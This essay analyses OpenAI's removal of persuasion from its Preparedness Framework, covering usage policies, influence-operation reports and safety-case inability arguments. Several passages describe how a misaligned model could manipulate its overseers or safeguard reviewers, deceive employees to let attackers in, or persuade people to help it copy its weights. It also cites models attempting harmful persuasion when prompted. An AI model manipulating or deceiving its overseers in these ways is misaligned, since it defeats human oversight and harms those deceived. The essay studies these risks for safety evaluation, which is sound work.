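But OpenAI's other thresholds are vague too. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must be able to help 0.01% of novices or all of them, yet OpenAI still uses it. Vagueness makes borderline cases harder to judge, but it isn't a decisive objection to having a threshold.

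The best argument for usage policies is that a developer can often catch misuse before it becomes very harmful. Stein-Perlman argues that biological and cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models offered through an API, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. This seems optimistic for biology, where the first serious misuse could kill thousands of people. The argument works better for influence campaigns, which usually need time to build an audience. Failing to notice a team of propagandists would also be much less harmful than failing to notice a team making a pathogen.

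Stein-Perlman thought that removing persuasion from the framework "seems right". He was not very worried about models changing people's views, which he saw as OpenAI's focus, but was "somewhat worried" about manipulation and deception. His position supports leaving propaganda to usage policies, but gives less support to relying on them when a model deceives its overseers.

### The case for thresholds

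Usage policies bind customers, so they do little about a misaligned model that deceives people on its own initiative. The developer could retrain or withdraw the model, but only after noticing the deception, which is less likely if the model is good at deceiving people. Testing the model beforehand would at least give some warning.

Usage policies also stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then run the model without an account and train away its refusals. In February, OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described influence operations that ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers. A threshold could have helped only if those models' developers had adopted one. The loss of control after release is a good argument for thresholds at companies that publish weights, and a weaker one for OpenAI's models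 that are available only through its own services.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to waiting until harm begins. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he accepts that a framework can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start. But he argues that persuasion might be impossible to stop, because the people who would have to stop it "would be persuaded not to". A model at OpenAI's old critical level could presumably convince its users that it wasn't at that level, and might convince other AI systems too. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI treated the danger as "mundane and reversible", and he doesn't expect it to stay that way.

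The argument is convincing for a model that can persuade almost anyone, but current models seem far from that. Mowshowitz believes the problem starts well below the critical level, though he doesn't say where. The effects in the 2026 experiments faded, which is some evidence that persuasion is reversible, though those experiments didn't test repeated conversations. Mowshowitz agrees that other teams at OpenAI, and society, should deal with medium-level persuasion, so his disagreement with the company is mainly about much more capable models.

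A threshold also makes a developer decide in advance which capabilities would worry it and then look for them. Mowshowitz argues that this has to happen "long before" a risk becomes a problem, and he regretted losing the low and medium levels because they helped people compare models. Enforcement records can't replace such a scale, because if OpenAI bans twice as many propagandists next year, the cause could be more persuasive models, better investigators or more propagandists signing up.

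Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems came closer to posing them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. There is little evidence for that motive. OpenAI kept its cyber and biology thresholds even though models were improving in those areas and safeguards there are probably more expensive than those for persuasion.

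Some people also worry that a company can change a usage policy quietly, though it can change a framework too. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) describes the October 2025 revision as reflecting "a universal set of policies", without specifying what became allowed or forbidden. OpenAI's persuasion threshold lasted less than 16 months, and Mowshowitz warned that the revised framework's change log was incomplete. The main advantage of a threshold here is that more people notice when it disappears. Fortune reported within a day that OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework.

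### Forethought's case for giving persuasion priority

The value of a threshold depends partly on how persuasive models will become. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that persuasion is among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. The argument has five steps:

- AI is already within the human range at manipulation and social influence.
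- It could soon be much better than the best people.
- Superhuman manipulation would be a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable ways for AI to take control from humans.
- Even without a takeover, it could be catastrophic, for instance by spreading false beliefs while people are trying to manage the arrival of superhuman AI.
- People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

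Linch uses "superhuman" to mean substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, not able to hypnotise people. This is a much broader skill than persuading someone in a short text conversation. Clark, in *Import AI 462* (2026), called the 2026 experiments "definitive" evidence that AI beats people at persuasion by text. Linch accepts the laboratory results but puts models from mid-2026 somewhere between ordinary people and professionals in real-world persuasion, partly because software companies have adopted language models unusually quickly and industries that depend on persuasion haven't.

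This gap makes a threshold hard to set. Recent models have probably already crossed any threshold that requires them to be more persuasive than professionals in a text conversation, with little visible effect on society. No good test exists for whether a model can match professionals in the real world.

The second step is the most uncertain. People have persuaded each other and resisted persuasion throughout their evolution, so superhuman persuasion may be harder to achieve than superhuman mathematics. Models have beaten champion debaters, but largely by writing more and faster.

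In a note in the article, Linch also writes that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, and that pausing AI may deserve a higher priority. If research is automated first, OpenAI's self-improvement category should trigger a warning before a persuasion threshold would. OpenAI would still need to know how persuasive its models were, because people supervising automated research would have to judge the models' explanations of their own work.

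### What OpenAI's political rules allow

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits people from creating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rules apply to every user, not just official campaigns.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech that a person will deliver | Creating campaign emails, texts or robocalls at scale |
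| Brainstorming slogans that someone will deliver | Writing messages tailored to individuals or groups for distribution, even if a person checks them first |
| Summarising polls for internal use | Working out which voter should receive which message |
| Preparing internal briefings | Running a campaign chatbot that talks to voters |

These rules depend on scale and automation, not on how persuasive the content is. A campaign can use ChatGPT to help write a highly persuasive speech that 50 million people will watch, but not to send even an unpersuasive text message to 5,000 voters. This distinction makes sense if the main danger is that AI makes persuasion cheap, as OpenAI argued in 2023. The rules also ban campaign chatbots, the use with the best evidence that models are more persuasive than people.

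The rules are harder to apply when a request could serve either a permitted or a prohibited purpose. They allow a campaign to analyse its data but not to decide which voter gets which message, and a request to group undecided voters by their main concern could be for either. Someone could also split a large job between many accounts so that each request looks harmless. OpenAI's pages on elections and campaigning don't give figures for how often people break the rules or how many violations the company detects.

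OpenAI uses other measures when someone simply asks ChatGPT about politics. It says it designs the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant viewpoints, and that it tests the model for political bias. These tests measure the model's own behaviour, so OpenAI already goes slightly beyond a usage policy alone.

### What OpenAI found in 2026

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far an operation's content has spread. Category 3 means the content reached several communities on several platforms, and category 4 means it reached mainstream media. The table shows the main cases from three of OpenAI's 2026 reports.

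| Operation | Reported | Main use of ChatGPT | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments about an alleged Russian cult leader's arrest in Argentina | February | Writing articles and comments | Low 4 |
| Articles about African politics under a fake academic's name | February | Writing articles and social media posts | Low 4 |
| Content for Rybar and other accounts | February | Writing and translating posts | High 3 |
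| Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | February | Editing a status report, after the model refused to help plan the campaign | None given |
| International Burke Institute, a fake expert community | August | Writing promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Russian "Dark Clark" operation in Latin America | October | Writing internal reports | 5 |
| Iranian operation with fake journalists | October | Writing and polishing articles | 4 |

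In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, Johnson (2026) described the two October cases as the first high-impact campaigns OpenAI had reported. But OpenAI had already rated two operations a low 4 in February, so only the rating of 5 was new.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* named the Russian operation after Mia Clark, the invented head of a Latin American think tank. The think tank's employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Johnson describes a fake audio clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it.

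None of this required an exceptionally persuasive model. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), AI-generated fakes were a minority of the Russian operatives' work, and the operatives mostly used ChatGPT to report to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. Monitoring revealed the think tank, which no capability test of the model's persuasiveness would have done.

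The August case is similar. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and found a much larger operation behind them. Of the 36 articles they checked on the fake institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

AI probably mattered more to the Iranian operation, which used seven invented authors to publish almost 100 articles. Linvill told NPR that AI helped the operatives write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which they would have struggled to do a few years earlier. But Johnson reports that the articles often got few comments or social media reactions.

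### Refusals and bans often move the problem

The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal to help plan it. In October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, and it refused. Later that month, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found that the campaign had little impact. Its YouTube videos got single-digit views, and by the user's own account, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. These removals may have done more to limit the campaign's impact than ChatGPT's refusal did.

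Banned users can also return. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation that came back after the company exposed it a year earlier, and that also used other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who used several AI models. Bans still slow propagandists down and force them to change their methods, but a ban by one company doesn't necessarily end a campaign.

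Monitoring can also be slow. The fake Bolivian audio circulated in May 2026, and OpenAI published its findings in October. The company may have banned the accounts earlier, but the operation had already caused a public reaction.

### What the threat reports can't establish

OpenAI reports the operations it finds, so its reports don't show how many it misses. If it publishes 10 cases in a year, there might have been 11 or 100. Operations that use only locally run models would leave no trace in OpenAI's records.

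The Breakout Scale also measures spread, not changes in belief. The Russian operation got a high rating partly because it drew a response from a politician. Operatives claimed to have tricked schools in Peru into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish report on one such event, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR. This shows that the story travelled far, but not that it changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine.

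Much of the evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate. The Russian operatives took credit for events they hadn't caused. In a romance scam run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

Private conversations are the largest gap in the evidence. OpenAI found likely Chinese accounts that drafted flattering emails to US officials and policy analysts, offering paid consulting work, but it couldn't determine whether anyone had sent them. In another case, involving the X account Focus Lens News, OpenAI had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering. Public posts are much easier to trace, yet the experiments found that models are most persuasive in conversation. The lack of known serious harm from AI-written private messages is therefore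 weak evidence that they are harmless.

These cases also all involve people misusing models, so they provide almost no evidence about whether a model might manipulate people on its own initiative.

### Options between the two

The smallest change would be to make persuasion a Research Category, with periodic reviews. But Stein-Perlman notes that it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure capabilities in the Research Categories, and OpenAI's promise to publish results mentions only Tracked Categories. The change seems worth making because it would take little effort, but persuasion could remain a Research Category for years without anyone outside the company seeing a result.

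An early-warning level would trigger further checks without blocking a release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line work roughly like this. A developer could set the level at the point where a model outperforms trained human persuaders in a randomised trial. If a model reached it, the developer might look for accounts holding thousands of similar conversations and test whether the model could persuade its own reviewers to approve a harmful action.

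Recent models have probably already reached such a level in text conversations. The warning would then be less informative about the next model, but it could still be useful if it triggered specific safeguards, as OpenAI's High rating for biology does.

Slow tests are also less of a problem for an early warning, because a developer wouldn't have to delay every release until a trial finished. OpenAI could run a large trial once a year and use cheaper tests to decide whether a new model needed its own. Cheap tests that are good enough are hard to find, though, since the same models ranked quite differently across the games OpenAI used in 2025.

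Developers could also test whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) studied whether leading models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, doesn't require exposing volunteers to terrorist propaganda to see if it works. According to *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, many models complied when asked to attempt such persuasion. In one example, Gemini tried to persuade a user to join the terrorist group ISIS.

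This is a useful check on refusals, and therefore on how well a usage policy works, but it doesn't measure how often a model manipulates people when nobody asks it to. Google DeepMind's large study didn't either, because even the model told not to deceive people had a hidden goal of persuading them.

A developer could test for unprompted manipulation by giving a model an ordinary task, such as comparing savings accounts or defending a plan it had written, and checking the response for false urgency, flattery or missing facts. This would help detect misaligned models, which usage policies mostly don't cover. But a model might behave better if it recognised the test, and a model that rarely manipulates people unprompted could still be very good at it when instructed.

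*Some ideas on how to handle mildly superpersuasive* suggests, among other measures, rephrasing a model's outputs before users see them. Rephrasing might remove tricks that depend on exact wording, but current models seem to persuade people by listing many relevant claims, and rephrasing would probably do little to weaken the effect of those.

Finally, OpenAI could keep relying on usage policies but test them properly. It could hire outsiders to run harmless mock influence campaigns through ordinary accounts, then publish how many it caught and how long that took. This would help fill the biggest gap in its threat reports, and would probably be more useful against propaganda than another score for how well a model writes. An early-warning level and tests for unprompted manipulation look more promising for the risk that a model deceives its own overseers.

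### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether repeated conversations have lasting effects, and run mock campaigns to measure how much monitoring misses. Later developments will show whether superhuman persuasion arrives before automated AI research. Mowshowitz and OpenAI also seem to disagree mainly about the factual question of whether people could recover from AI persuasion after it had started to do serious harm.

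Other disagreements are about what counts as a catastrophe. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, and to people in authoritarian states. A chatbot that ruined one child's life would have done something terrible, but that wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Linch also counts as catastrophic the entrenchment of preferences that people wouldn't have reached through better reflection, which might never kill or injure anyone. Even if researchers knew exactly how many votes a chatbot had changed, people could still disagree about whether a stolen election in which nobody died was a catastrophe.

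Who should be responsible for persuasion risk is a separate question from how large the risk is. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, suggested to Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators, or as one to handle under its existing rules on model development and use.

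## What does leaving persuasion out do to claims that a model cannot cause catastrophe?

A developer that tests a model and finds no dangerous capabilities may conclude that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. This is an inability argument, and it can only be as good as the developer's list of dangerous capabilities. Leaving persuasion off the list weakens the argument, because a model that can't do something dangerous itself might be able to persuade a person to do it.

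Inability arguments are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

### How an inability argument works

In its simplest form, an inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Coverage: every realistic route to catastrophe requires the model to have at least one capability on a list.
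- Test results: the model lacks every capability on the list.
- Conclusion: the model can't cause a catastrophe by any realistic route.

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, compare this to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. An infant can't steal the diamond even if nobody guards it. An inability argument likewise has to hold without any safeguards, even if the developer has published the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

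1. A red team (people who play the part of attackers) has identified strategies that users or the AI could use to cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed safe "proxy tasks", and a model that fails these couldn't carry out the strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of how to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's abilities.
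5. The model will go on failing while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real attackers and the AI itself.

In one of their examples, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions for making a biological weapon. The proxy task is a set of questions about developing such weapons, with a pass mark of 50%.

It's easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one. A single success proves ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or software. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a margin of safety, for example by checking that the model also fails easier versions of the dangerous task.

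*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through a similar argument for cyberattacks. It divides the risk into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. For each scenario, the developer chooses proxy tasks, decides what score would be worrying, and tests the model. At most steps, the developer has to claim that it hasn't left out anything important.

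### The coverage premise

In this template, the cyber argument falls under a broader claim that the developer has identified all the major areas of risk. Goemans and colleagues don't try to prove this claim, and expect developers to rely on outside assessors, including governments, to support it. Leaving out persuasion could make the claim false, so a developer with perfect cyber and biological safety cases could still be wrong that its model can't cause a catastrophe.

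Leaving persuasion out of the list of capabilities to test makes it easier for a model to pass every test, but it also makes it harder to defend the premise that the list covers every way the model could cause catastrophe. If the list were empty, every model would pass, and this would not show that any of them is unable to cause catastrophe.

The coverage premise can fail in two ways if persuasion isn't on the list. First, some routes to catastrophe might require little except persuasion, such as convincing a political leader to start a war. Second, persuasion can substitute for a capability that is on the list. For example, making a pathogen takes biological skill, but a model with a low biology score might get that skill by convincing a trained biologist to help, so the low score alone doesn't rule out this route.

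*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI acting against human interests would have to rely on people for physical tasks until robots are as dexterous and common as people. It adds that persuasion would be especially effective where a few people hold most of the power, because the AI would have fewer people to convince.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to make a compelling case, for each capability threshold, that it hadn't overlooked a threat carrying "a substantial amount of risk". Under the weapons threshold, such threats could have included a model persuading a biologist to help. But a political influence campaign would probably have fallen outside the requirement, because Anthropic had no threshold for persuasion. In a footnote, the company recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it didn't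 yet understand the capability well enough to include it. That's a fair reason not to set a precise threshold, but it also makes it harder to be confident that the thresholds cover every important risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises Anthropic for not explaining how it would make the required case in practice.

In April 2025, OpenAI said that its models' limitations had made them safe to deploy "in the areas tracked under the Preparedness Framework". This was narrower than claiming that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe at all. OpenAI removed persuasion from those areas in the same document, so the claim could remain true, but it covered less than before.

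Adding persuasion back wouldn't make the list complete. For example, a model with access to money might hire people, which takes little persuasive skill. Linch excludes unskilled financial inducement from the definition of persuasion for this kind of reason. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some threats, and Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. A developer can't be blamed much for missing a threat that nobody has thought of, but OpenAI had already named persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe in 2023, so it should explain why the coverage premise holds without persuasion.

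Even a carefully written argument may have little evidence for its assumptions about what a catastrophe requires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked safety case based partly on the claim that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a top human to cause unacceptable harm. It lists the objection that this is "an intuitive analogy and not evidence". The case also relies on the AI lacking situational awareness, or an understanding of its own circumstances, and lists the objection that an AI without this could still cause harm. A developer could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that a catastrophe requires the model to have technical skill.

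Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a developer's safety case alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the model is dangerous. Their reason is that safety arguments often leave out important threats, and the people assessing them may not notice. Outside experts would probably include persuasion in a risk case for a 2026 model, since models have beaten champion debaters in text conversations.

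### A model that is good only at persuasion

Suppose a developer tests a model and finds that it gives novices no useful help with pathogens and can't find flaws in well-defended systems. The developer doesn't test persuasion, but the model is better than almost any human at persuading people in writing, including over weeks of correspondence.

The table shows which claims the developer's tests would still support.

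| Claim | Do the tests support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't teach a novice to make a pathogen | Yes | Being persuasive doesn't make its biology correct |
| The model can't hack into a well-defended network by finding flaws | Yes | Finding flaws takes technical skill |
| A group of novices with the model can't make a pathogen | Partly | They might use it to recruit or deceive a trained biologist |
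| An attacker with the model can't get into a well-defended network | No | An employee might let the attacker in |
| The model can't cause a catastrophe without human direction | No | This also depends on its planning, its autonomy and the people it can reach |
| The model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe | No | The developer hasn't shown that persuasion isn't enough |

Leaving persuasion out doesn't affect claims about what the model itself knows and can do, but it weakens claims about what people can achieve with it. This matters because safety frameworks are meant to prevent harmful outcomes. The developer hasn't ruled out that the model could cause a catastrophe, though the omission doesn't show that it could.

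The network is much more vulnerable than the laboratory. Suppose 2,000 employees each have the access an attacker needs, and the model has a 0.1% chance of deceiving each of them. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one employee lets the attacker in is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Suppose a weapon requires two specialists with different skills, and the model can contact 50 people with each skill. With the same 0.1% chance per person, it has about a 4.9% chance of finding a helper for each skill, but only about a 0.2% chance of finding helpers for both. The real chance per person would probably be much lower, because knowingly helping to make a weapon is a far bigger step than opening a file, although the model might not have to reveal the purpose of the work.

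These calculations leave out people who refuse and report the message. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being deceived and a 1% chance of reporting the message, and the first report ends the attack, the attacker succeeds only about one time in eleven. That assumes the model contacts people one at a time. Contacting everyone at once would give the defenders less time to react.

### How much can persuasion replace?

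The best reply to the example is that persuasion doesn't create skill or access, so the model would have to persuade someone who can already do the dangerous thing. This reply is strong for biological weapons, because few people have the skills and a helper would have to do difficult work for a long time. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since thousands of ordinary employees have passwords. It hardly helps with political leaders, who already have the power that the model would be persuading them to use.

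A developer could also point out that terrorists and spies have always tried to recruit experts. If the model is no better at recruiting them than a skilled human, it may add little risk. But a small group without a skilled recruiter might still benefit from using the model, which would cost almost nothing.

Another reply is that a long persuasion campaign also takes planning and autonomy, so a developer could rule it out by showing that a model lacks those. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) suggest an argument of this kind in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, where they propose testing for three abilities that a manipulative model might need: situational awareness, strategic planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people think and feel).

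However, Dassanayake and colleagues consider this indirect argument weaker than testing manipulation itself, because it assumes that the abilities on the list cover every way the model could manipulate someone. They note that a model with good theory of mind but poor planning might still manipulate people in short conversations. A human attacker could also do the planning and use the model only to write the messages.

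The reply about planning and autonomy has become less convincing as models have improved. It was reasonable for a 2024 chatbot that lost track of long tasks, but less so for Astra, which worked on its browser attack for more than a day. OpenAI has no threshold for Long-range Autonomy, so it couldn't just point to a test that Astra had passed.

Other categories already cover some persuasion. Goemans and colleagues include spear phishing among the attack methods that a cyber safety case should consider. They also recommend starting with the easiest ways to cause harm, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. For the imaginary model, the easiest cyberattack would be deceiving an employee, so a developer that followed this advice would have to test persuasion even without a separate category for it.

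A developer could repair much of the coverage premise by asking in every category whether the model could get a person to do the part it can't do itself. Dassanayake and colleagues propose something similar for a safety case which claims that a model won't copy its own weights out of the company. The developer would argue separately that the model can't do so by a cyberattack and that it can't do so by manipulating someone.

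But a category for cyber risk wouldn't cover a campaign to change a country's politics, or a model that convinces a leader to do something disastrous. Leaving persuasion out therefore still creates a gap, though probably a smaller one than the worked example first suggests. How serious the gap is depends mostly on whether persuasion can lead to severe harm without a technical attack, which is the part of the problem with the least evidence.

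### A low rating and no rating

Readers can easily mistake a missing persuasion rating for a low one. If a system card rates biology and cybersecurity High but doesn't mention persuasion, they may assume that the developer checked persuasion and found nothing worrying.

The difference matters because a good test should change how likely a danger seems. Suppose there's a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously persuasive, and a developer has a test that correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If the model gets a low rating, the chance falls to about 3%, but without a test it stays at 20%.

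A low rating from a bad test isn't much better than no rating. Suppose a test gives a low rating to half of all dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. If a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test, a low rating reduces that chance only to 17%. The codeword game that xAI used for Grok 4.20 may be closer to this kind of test.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models weren't demonstrably close to a threshold but it still couldn't rule out the risk. OpenAI has made similar precautionary decisions for biology and cybersecurity. If persuasion has no threshold, neither approach applies to it, so uncertainty about persuasion triggers no extra safeguards.

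Outside research can partly replace a developer's tests. Here it makes the missing rating more worrying, because in the 2026 experiments several leading models were more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. It would be unreasonable to assume that a newer model is weak at persuasion just because its developer hasn't rated it.

Properly justifying a low rating would take a lot of work. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that realistic manipulation tests need human participants. As an example of a strict standard, they suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeded, meeting that standard would take about 4,600 attempts per task, since 0.999⁴⁶⁰³ is about 0.01. If every attempt needed a new participant, testing two tasks would take more people than the 6,923 whom researchers tried to persuade in the 2026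 experiments.

That is possible. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* reports that the UK AI Security Institute has studied AI influence on nearly 100,000 participants. But such a test would be a waste of money for a model already known to be persuasive, because the model would almost certainly fail it. A developer would learn more by testing whether the model could get people to do specific dangerous things, such as ignoring a security rule. In 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tested whether a model could use manipulation to achieve a misaligned goal of this kind.

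### Why a medium rating never showed inability

OpenAI's earlier persuasion ratings had never supported a good argument that a model could not cause catastrophe, so OpenAI did not lose one by removing persuasion. A medium rating meant a model could persuade people about as well as a typical person.

To conclude from a medium rating that a model could not cause a catastrophe, OpenAI would have needed to show that a catastrophe requires more than medium persuasion. A reasonable argument for this is that billions of people are as persuasive as a typical person and very few of them cause catastrophes, so ordinary persuasive skill can't be enough by itself.

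But a model lets people use that skill with little time or money, which was OpenAI's original worry. A typical person can't write to every employee of every bank in an afternoon. Ordinary persuasion might also be enough to cause a catastrophe when combined with other skills. For example, a hacker might only need to persuade one person to reveal a password.

The medium level also covered too wide a range to provide a margin of safety, since two models rated medium could differ enormously. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could reasonably argue that low hacking and autonomy ratings made many routes to catastrophe unlikely. It couldn't make the same argument from the persuasion rating, although that rating did allow a release under OpenAI's own rules.

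### What changed after the High and Critical ratings

Inability arguments stop working once models become capable enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them, but that models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds, after which developers would need other arguments. Clymer and colleagues thought that a model able to automate half the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

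OpenAI reached this point with biology in July 2025 and with cybersecurity in February 2026. That same month, Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* predicts that future versions of its worked safety case will drop the inability argument.

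Astra can carry out a serious cyberattack, so no one can now argue that it is safe because it lacks that capability. OpenAI has to argue instead that its safeguards will prevent a catastrophe. Persuasion is therefore less important as a substitute for hacking skill, which Astra already has, but more important as a way to get past the safeguards that depend on people.

For malicious users, OpenAI's 2025 framework lists three kinds of claim that a developer might make:

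- The model refuses harmful requests, and users can't get around the refusals.
- Automated systems and human staff catch misuse before it does too much harm.
- The company gives access only to people it can trust.

Refusals don't depend directly on human judgement, but staff may have to decide whether a suspicious account is harmless, and the company has to decide whom to trust. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included vetting partners who wanted looser safeguards and sending difficult cases to human reviewers. A dishonest applicant could use a persuasive model to write a convincing application. The reviewer might still reject it after checking the applicant's identity and employer, so persuasion matters most where the company relies on what people tell it.

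OpenAI's possible safeguards against misaligned models include human and AI oversight and restrictions on what the model can access. Persuasion can't get a model past a restriction that no one can lift, but if someone can lift it, the model might be able to influence that person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how models tried to influence real people during safety tests.

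Clymer and colleagues point out that an argument from safeguards has much the same structure as an inability argument. The developer claims that the model and its users can't get past the safeguards, rather than that the model can't cause a catastrophe. This claim also needs a list of strategies, and the list is incomplete if it leaves out persuading the people who operate the safeguards. The developer therefore still relies on the coverage premise after rating a model High or Critical.

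Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that a safety argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings may at first rely heavily on the limits of a model's capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably also need monitoring, restrictions and evidence that the model isn't inclined to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic warns that much of the safety evidence for models that can automate AI research might be suspect, because AI systems could have manipulated it. The company still sets no separate threshold for persuasion.

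OpenAI's Research Categories also cover capabilities that could "undermine the safeguards we rely on" for other risks. Because people play a role in those safeguards, OpenAI has another reason to make persuasion a Research Category. This reason became stronger three months after OpenAI removed persuasion, when the company first released a model that depended on safeguards for its safety in biology.

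Existing persuasion experiments would be only a rough guide to this risk. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics or charity, while a safety reviewer has training, can consult colleagues and may expect a model to be misleading. Reviewers might be much harder to persuade, although they read a model's work day after day and may come to trust it. OpenAI could test this by giving its reviewers a mix of safe and unsafe proposals, having a model argue for all of them, and measuring how many unsafe ones the reviewers approve.
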